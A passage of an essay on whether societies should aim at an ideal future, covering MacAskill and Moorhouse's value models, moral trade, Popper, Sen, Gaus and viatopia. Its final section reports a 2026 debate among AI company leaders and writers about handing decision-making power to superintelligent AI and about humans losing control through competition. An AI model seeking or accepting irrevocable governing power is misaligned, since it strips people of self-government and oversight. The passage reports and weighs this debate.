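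## How much is lost by falling short of the best

Premise 6 is that aiming at the best society is a good way to get something near it. The premise matters only if the best society would be much better than the one people would build anyway. If a rich, free and peaceful society had 95% of the value of the best one, people could stop there and avoid the risks of going further.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that such a society would probably fall far short of the best. Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

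### Measuring a future with a gamble

To measure what share of the possible value this society has, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one in 10,000 possible futures would be as good or better. A "eutopia", or near-best future, has a value of at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 0.5.

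If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, the value of any other future can be set by comparing it with a gamble between those two. If someone is indifferent between common-sense utopia for certain and an 80% chance of the best feasible future with a 20% chance of extinction, then common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 to them. If it were worth less than 0.5, humanity should give it up for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

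Most people would refuse that coin toss. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) admit that their own intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

As with Harsanyi's utilities, these numbers reflect attitudes to risk as well as how good each outcome is. Someone might think the best future is a thousand times better than common-sense utopia and still refuse to bet everyone's existence on it. Their refusal would give common-sense utopia a high value on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore have to show that people should be more willing to gamble than they are. They offer two arguments, one about hidden flaws and one about how value grows with resources.

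### One flaw among many virtues

For most of history, people lived in societies with slavery or the subjugation of women, and many of them saw nothing wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. A common-sense utopia could make mistakes just as serious, and its citizens could be perfectly content and never notice what was lost. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and let them outvote everyone else. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs today.

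These examples show that almost any choice would look like a catastrophe on some moral view, but not that a single society would contain many catastrophes by the standards of any one view. An environmentalist may want other galaxies left untouched, while a utilitarian wants happy people to fill them. A compromise would disappoint both, but each would object to only one of the society's choices.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

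Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile (0.48), which they use for comparison. But they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is worth 0.64, and the 75th-percentile future is worth only 5% of that.

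The table shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. The second column assumes that the five factors always have equal scores, and the third assumes that the value of a future is the average of the scores instead of their product.

| | Independent, multiplied | Identical, multiplied | Independent, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average future | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
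| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 75th percentile as a share of the 99.99th | 5% | 24% | 64% |
| Futures that are mostly great | 0.6% | 13% | 62% |

On the total view, value is the number of people times their average welfare, so multiplying those factors is right. Multiplication is less convincing for a factor such as art, because a happy, free society without art would lose the value of art but its people would still be happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain may have a level of wellbeing much closer to a typical person's than to that of people with exceptionally good lives. The loss from the pain is large, but far smaller than the model gives when a factor is close to zero.

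The independence of the factors is also doubtful, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably treat animals well too. Moorhouse agreed in a comment that correlation between factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. In the table, correlation raises the average more than fivefold.

Common-sense utopia isn't a random draw either, since its description guarantees high scores for happiness and freedom. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the average future would be worth 29% of the best feasible one. The multiplicative model shows how a good society could lose most of the possible value, but it gives little reason to think that common-sense utopia would.

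The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, an omission that *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two disasters would then multiply into a positive value. Replying to a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused and don't consider them very unlikely.

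### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a list of flaws, is that nearly every plausible moral view is "fussy". A fussy view counts very few likely futures (less than 1%, say) as mostly great, assuming that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. An "easygoing" view counts many futures as mostly great.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity's descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, confined to the solar system, would have even less.

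A civilisation could use every galaxy and still fall far short of the best, because some uses of a galaxy may be far better than others. If the best use of a galaxy produced 1,000 units of value and a merely excellent one produced 10, a civilisation that put every galaxy to excellent use would get only 1% of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real distribution probably looks something like this. They cite Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though they doubt he would have made the trade. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what minds unlike ours could feel, but the argument from the number of galaxies doesn't depend on it.

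A linear view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find this absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that it can seem fanatical, and that this is a reason to consider views on which value has an upper limit.

### Views with an upper limit

A simple formula shows how value can have an upper limit. Let *x* be the amount of good in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias, and let its value be *x*/(1 + *x*). One common-sense utopia then has a value of 0.5, nine have a value of 0.9, and no amount of good has a value above 1.

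If the limit applies to the whole universe, it hardly changes anything. Suppose alien civilisations have already created the equivalent of 1,000 common-sense utopias. The curve is then so nearly straight that humanity adds 1.998 times as much value by contributing two more utopias as by contributing one. The universe is probably large enough to contain far more aliens than this example assumes, so the view is linear in practice and just as fussy as other linear views.

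The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. If the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia can achieve most of the value it allows. The result also depends on how the view treats bad things, such as lives full of suffering. One version applies the formula to goods and bads separately and subtracts the second result from the first. Another subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the formula to what is left.

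| Future | Counted separately | Counted together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Separate counting makes the value of a large civilisation very fragile. Suppose people settled all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach and used one part in 10²² of their resources for bad things. That would amount to one star system of bads, which would cancel half the value of everything else. Ten bad star systems would cancel about 91%. If bads count for more than goods, smaller amounts would cancel as much value.

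Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate counting is fussy too. But they start by assuming that common-sense utopia has at least half the possible value, so their argument can't show that it falls far short. A society that stayed around one star and used the same tiny share of its resources for bad things would lose almost nothing. On this view, the danger is expanding without eliminating nearly all suffering. A modest, peaceful society could still do well, unless bads weigh so heavily that even its small amount of suffering matters a lot.

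Counting goods and bads together, with a low limit on the difference humanity makes, produces a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept is easygoing. They have several objections to it:

- A million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad would cancel out. Adding one common-sense utopia would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.
- A view that considers only humanity's difference can prefer one plan to another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.
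- If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour extinction.

The commenter OscarD proposed a version that avoids the first problem by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so another happy solar system would hardly change the result. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest form of this view, and that the other two problems remain. These problems are serious, but linear views have serious problems too, including the preference for a 0.001% gamble.

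MacAskill has since worked with Christian Tarsney on a new kind of limit. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill explains that each near-copy of an existing life or experience adds less value than the one before. On this view, even a future full of joyful and varied human lives could miss most of the possible value, because it would contain no minds alien to us. He says the view probably won't persuade people who see nothing wrong with endless copies of the best life.

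### Averaging across moral views

Someone who can't decide between these views might average the values they assign. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with one unbounded view and two bounded ones, each equally likely to be right. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was, because the best feasible future turned out to be so much larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill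 prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, which lowers the average, but they call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't insist on any one method. The answer for someone who is unsure about ethics therefore depends on an unsettled choice of method.

The whole argument also assumes a complete ranking, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) calls "a very substantive assumption". A value pluralist may be unable to rank common-sense utopia against a gamble on the best future when the chance of success is anywhere between 20% and 80%. Common-sense utopia then has no single value on the scale and can only be placed somewhere in that range. If the leading candidates are incomparable, as North and South were, there is no single best future from which to measure the loss.

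Common-sense utopia wouldn't be bleak even if it scored very low. Moorhouse warns in the discussion thread that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make one worth 0.00001 sound barren, although its joy and freedom would be real and could exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

### Whether people would find the target

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion paper to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines whether future people would aim at the best outcomes in the same way.

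People would aim for the best society if most of them came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can supply them easily, someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement will want very different things. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

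Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people's moral views will converge. Much of it came from oppressed groups demanding better treatment, which chickens can't do and which digital minds might be designed not to do. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people might ignore their moral advice or choose advisers who already agree with them.

Forethought also argues that if there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learned them would have little desire to act on them, and that if there aren't, nothing would lead different people to the same answer. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure might disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best, and that could make each one's ideal future nearly worthless to the other. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that Forethought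 assumes without argument that people would discover moral truths through reflection.

### Trade between moral views

Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that leave both sides believing that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, Bob might start recycling, which matters to Annie, if she stops littering, which matters to him.

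The same idea could work on a larger scale. Suppose one group wants common-sense utopia and another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happiness. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest, the first gets nearly everything it wants and the second gives up only one galaxy in 20 billion. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they could create people who have both.

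Trade achieves much less between groups with different linear views. If ten such groups have equal shares of the galaxies, and no galaxy can be used in a way that satisfies more than one group, each gets 10% of what it wants however they bargain. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 wanted to promote the good for its own sake, such people would make up about 1% of everyone with roughly linear preferences. Others with such preferences might want to collect more galaxies for themselves.

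Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This suggests that even very rich people don't run out of selfish uses for their money. But individual giving may understate what people would agree to do together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 1,000 people own a galaxy each. Each gains 1 unit by keeping their own galaxy and 0.01 for every galaxy that anyone devotes to such a good. Acting alone, each keeps their galaxy. If they all agree to contribute, each gains 10 units instead of 1. This has the same structure as the shared fund of coins, so it too requires binding agreements.

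Threats are the greatest danger to trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. The table summarises Forethought's view of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

| Correct moral view | Some people carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit, goods and bads counted together, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
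| Low limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless it is unusually compatible with other views | Unlikely |

The optimism in the second row is hard to reconcile with the figure of one part in 10²². If that figure is right, people would have to prevent threats and also eliminate almost every other source of suffering across 20 billion galaxies.

Moral trade also helps only if some people hold the correct view and have enough power to bargain. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a very specific and perhaps unlikely set of conditions. Forethought agrees that concentrated power would make it less likely that anyone with the right values would be able to take part in the bargaining. A majority could also ban whatever a minority valued most.

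MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) says that this estimate leaves aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses similar figures to compare making humanity's survival more likely with making the future better if humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible one, removing all risk to survival would raise expected value by 2% of the best future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged but achieving the best future whenever humanity survives would raise it by 72%. MacAskill accepts that the second task may be much harder.

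Carl Shulman argued in a comment that this comparison undermines itself. If the value of the future depends on many factors and people get most of them wrong, fixing one might raise that value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, which is still almost nothing. Far more is at stake in worlds where people would get nearly everything right unless some disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, stopped them. MacAskill agreed that this would hold for 100 factors but thought it might not for five, because people could try to fix the last factor in a world that had the other four right. Such worlds are rare in the five-factor model, where only about one future in 2,200 scores above 0.9 on at least four factors. They would be more common if the factors were correlated, but then the average future would also be closer to the best.

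## Whether an ideal society should guide action

Even if a best society exists and falling short of it would be a great loss, people could do worse by aiming for it than by ignoring it. They have to act before they know much about it, and each step changes the lives of people already alive.

### Popper's case for small reforms

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then tries to rebuild everything to match it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils of the present society, such as hunger or unemployment, and tries to remove them one by one.

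Popper preferred the piecemeal engineer mainly because people can learn from small reforms. If a government introduces ten reforms in one year and crime rises, any of them could be responsible, and some may have reduced it. If it introduces only one, it has a much better idea of what to repeal. Repeal is also easier when the rest of society is unchanged. A full reconstruction takes decades, so it needs rulers strong enough to keep to the plan. Those rulers will have to ignore or silence many complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. Their successors may also want a different kind of society by the time the reconstruction is finished.

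These problems arise even if the blueprint is right, but Popper's case doesn't cover every kind of change. Some reforms fail unless they happen all at once. In 1967, for example, Sweden had to move all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at the same time. Popper counted even constitutional reform as piecemeal, so he cared about whether people could learn from a change and correct it. His advice is least useful for choices that nobody can undo, even if they look small.

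### Comparing societies without an ideal

A piecemeal reformer has to be able to tell that one society is better than another. Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dominated later political philosophy, thought philosophers should first work out what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen (2008) argues in *The Idea of Justice* that we can compare societies without doing this. The United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, would clearly have been more just if everyone had been insured, though still not perfectly just. Similarly, someone can judge a Picasso better than a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture.

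Sen goes further in his book *The Idea of Justice*, writing that identifying a fully just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, 2010). It isn't sufficient because societies fall short in different ways. Suppose people in the best feasible society live to 110 and govern themselves. Two other societies, North and South, each fall short in one respect: people in North don't govern themselves, and people in South die 20 years earlier. A description of the best society doesn't show which shortfall is worse.

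The philosopher A. John Simmons defended Rawls's approach in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). In his view, which of two lower peaks is higher matters conclusively only if both are on equally feasible routes to the highest one. Suppose a country scores 50 on some measure of justice. Insuring most workers through their employers would raise the score to 60, while starting a small public scheme would raise it to 55. If the country chooses employer insurance, the insured workers then vote against paying for anyone else, and the score stays at 60. If it chooses the public scheme, the scheme grows and raises the score to 90 after 20 years. A reformer who compares only next year's results would choose employer insurance.

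This is a good reason to look ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone needs an ideal. Over a century, the first option averages 60 and the second 83. A voter can prefer the second without knowing whether some other system would score 95. Sen's method works as long as people compare whole histories instead of single years.

An ideal can still help people think of options. Someone who has never imagined universal insurance may see no point in starting a small public scheme. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, similarly values utopias because they make readers question conditions that theories of justice usually treat as fixed, such as scarcity and mortality. He adds that moving closer to a utopia can make a society worse off.

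### The theorem of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if a society can't meet one of several conditions for an optimum, meeting the others may make things worse. This result is known as the general theorem of the second best.

Suppose one company makes all of a country's paint and pollutes a river. When it sells *Q* tins, the price of each is £(100 − *Q*). Each tin costs £20 to make and does £30 of damage to the river. The optimum requires both that companies compete and that polluters pay for the damage they do. The table shows how many tins are sold in each case and the total gain, which is the value of the paint to its buyers minus production costs and damage.

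| | No pollution tax | Tax of £30 a tin |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 40 tins, £1,200 | 25 tins, £938 |
| Many competing companies | 80 tins, £800 | 50 tins, £1,250 |

Suppose a paint company has a monopoly and pollutes a river. It keeps the price high by making less paint, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the company but can't tax pollution, perhaps because the river belongs to another country, output doubles and the total gain falls by a third. If it taxes the pollution but leaves the monopoly in place, the country gets too little paint. The country ends up better off than it started only if the government does both.

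A utopian who knows the optimum but can carry out only half of it will therefore do harm. A piecemeal reformer who tries the changes separately will reverse each of them and stay at £1,200. Both would do better to work out the result of every combination, but they would need data, such as how much damage each tin does. If the damage were less than £20 a tin, breaking up the company would help even without a tax.

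### Gaus's rugged landscape

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictured this problem as a landscape in which similar societies are close together and height represents how just each one is. If every institution worked independently of the others, the landscape would be a single smooth hill. People could reach the top by always walking uphill, so they wouldn't need an ideal. But institutions affect one another, as the monopoly and the tax do, and this makes the landscape rugged, with many peaks. If it were so rugged that a society's height was unrelated to its neighbours' heights, knowing where the summit was would not help people judge the next step. An ideal is therefore a useful guide only when the landscape is between these extremes.

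In such a landscape, the nearest improvement may lead away from the best possible society. People also know much less about societies very different from their own than about similar ones. They often have to choose between a fairly certain improvement and an ideal they barely understand. Gaus feared that people devoted to the ideal would keep giving up such improvements, which is the "tyranny" of his title.

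How good this choice is depends on how well people can predict. Suppose a society at a height of 50 can take one safe step to a peak of 60, or four steps in the other direction, across a valley, to a peak of 90. The planners have the same chance of getting each of the four steps right, and any mistake leaves the society stuck in the valley at 40.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of reaching the high peak | Expected height |
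|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 52 |
| 80% | 41% | 60 |
| 90% | 66% | 73 |

The society should take the safe step if its planners are right 70% of the time, but head for the high peak if they are right 90% of the time and only expected height matters.

A much better predictor, such as an advanced AI, would therefore weaken Gaus's point about distance, though no predictor can know in advance what a society will later discover. The valley would remain, and the people who had to live at 40 might never see the high peak. They could reasonably ask why they should make that sacrifice. A predictor would also make an ideal less necessary, because it could compare whole routes directly.

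People with different values also disagree about how good each possible society would be, so one person's ideal may rank low for another. Carroll, in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, agrees with Gaus that finding the ideal and the route to it is harder than defenders of ideals suppose, but argues that disagreement is purely a problem of knowledge. If so, better evidence could help here too, though if Berlin is right about values, some disagreement will remain however much evidence we have.

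### Viatopia

MacAskill has proposed a target that requires less foresight. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay he published in January, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep many careers open. Such a society would have two kinds of advantage:

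- **Things that are useful whatever people are aiming for:** material abundance, scientific and technological ability, ways to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.
- **Things that help a society steer:** a wide range of futures still open, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win over time, decision-making that helps people get what they value, and enough stability to protect all this.

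MacAskill calls the list provisional. He rejects utopianism because past generations were confident about ideal societies that now look appalling. He sees much to like in what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, but thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. A protopian who tackles the most urgent problem might choose the faster cures, while someone aiming for viatopia would ask which choice would leave humanity better placed afterwards.

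*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with footnotes and readers' comments, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This standard is demanding, since MacAskill estimates that the future is worth only 5–10% of the best one if humanity survives. But it is lax about risk, because a society with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, even though the list includes a "very low" risk of catastrophe. A society certain to achieve a future worth 40% of the best would fall short.

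The commenter David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The teenager example partly answers him, because people often agree on good preparation while disagreeing about goals. But we know education is useful because millions of people have tried it, and nobody has watched a civilisation prepare for superintelligence. Mathers also notes that MacAskill doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power. Another commenter, Simon, asks where viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both want most of what is on the list.

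Gaining one item on the list without the others can also do harm. More technological ability without better ways to avoid war could mean worse wars, as the theorem of the second best would lead us to expect. MacAskill modelled his list on Rawls's "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want. In his lecture, Sen makes a related criticism of these goods, pointing out that a disabled person can do far less than others with the same income. Two societies could likewise have equal wealth and knowledge but use them very differently.

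A deeper objection is that judging which societies are "well placed" already assumes some values. To a believer sure that God has revealed how people should live, keeping other futures open means leaving room for error and sin. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but Wei Dai, another commenter, observes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks progress would require a method of moral reflection so convincing that everyone accepted it. A society that made its viatopian institutions hard to overturn would also close off some futures to protect the rest.

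Viatopia still assumes much less than a full utopia. People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy can agree that they don't want an engineered virus to kill them. The steering conditions are more contentious, because they favour open debate and individual reflection over tradition and authority.

### Who decides

Two societies could have the same laws, the same wealth and equally healthy people, but in one the citizens debated and chose their institutions, while in the other an AI worked out that these institutions were the best and imposed them. Anyone who thinks self-government is part of a good society will say that the second one lacks something. A more intelligent AI could not fix this by improving the design, because the problem is who made the choice. MacAskill's definitions allow this view because he counts the whole history of a society as the outcome, so someone who holds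 it can deny that a benevolent dictator's future is near-best, however pleasant it is.

People can come to accept an imposed arrangement as their own. American occupiers drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution, and the Japanese have never amended it, though they could have. An AI that set up a good society and left its citizens free to change it would take much less from them than one that kept control.

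In November 2026, companies building AI began to disagree publicly about how much power to give it. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so is irrational, much like insisting on human drivers when self-driving cars are safer. An old Anthropic slide described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills quoted Amodei's February remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but also his statement that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge".

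Executives at Anthropic's rivals argued for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Altman also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future is "a terrible sales pitch".

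Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei added that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". In the full post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, on which he called his view "mixed". He also accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling similar products.

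Observers disagree about whether the denial is credible. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. He adds that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

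None of these executives publicly defended government by AI, but the writer Scott Alexander did. In *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that a state is a service provider, so people should automate it if machines do the job better. He asks readers to imagine an election in which one candidate is an AI that cannot lie, wants only to serve the public and agrees with them more than any human candidate does. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

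Much of this disagreement depends on whether people could take the power back. Voters who elect an AI for four years are still governing themselves. In one of Alexander's milder proposals, each citizen has an AI representative that votes as they would if they were better informed, and the citizen can overrule it. But if people give an AI power that they can never withdraw, they stop governing themselves. A right to take power back is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Alexander notes that would-be tyrants now need the cooperation of soldiers and workers, and that AI could replace both.

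People could also lose control without voting to give it up. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, imagines a firm whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thinks many people in the industry expect this outcome because they consider it inevitable, not because they consider it good.

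If competition can take control away like this, the most important decision may come long before any handover. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but didn't ask whether Anthropic should build it.
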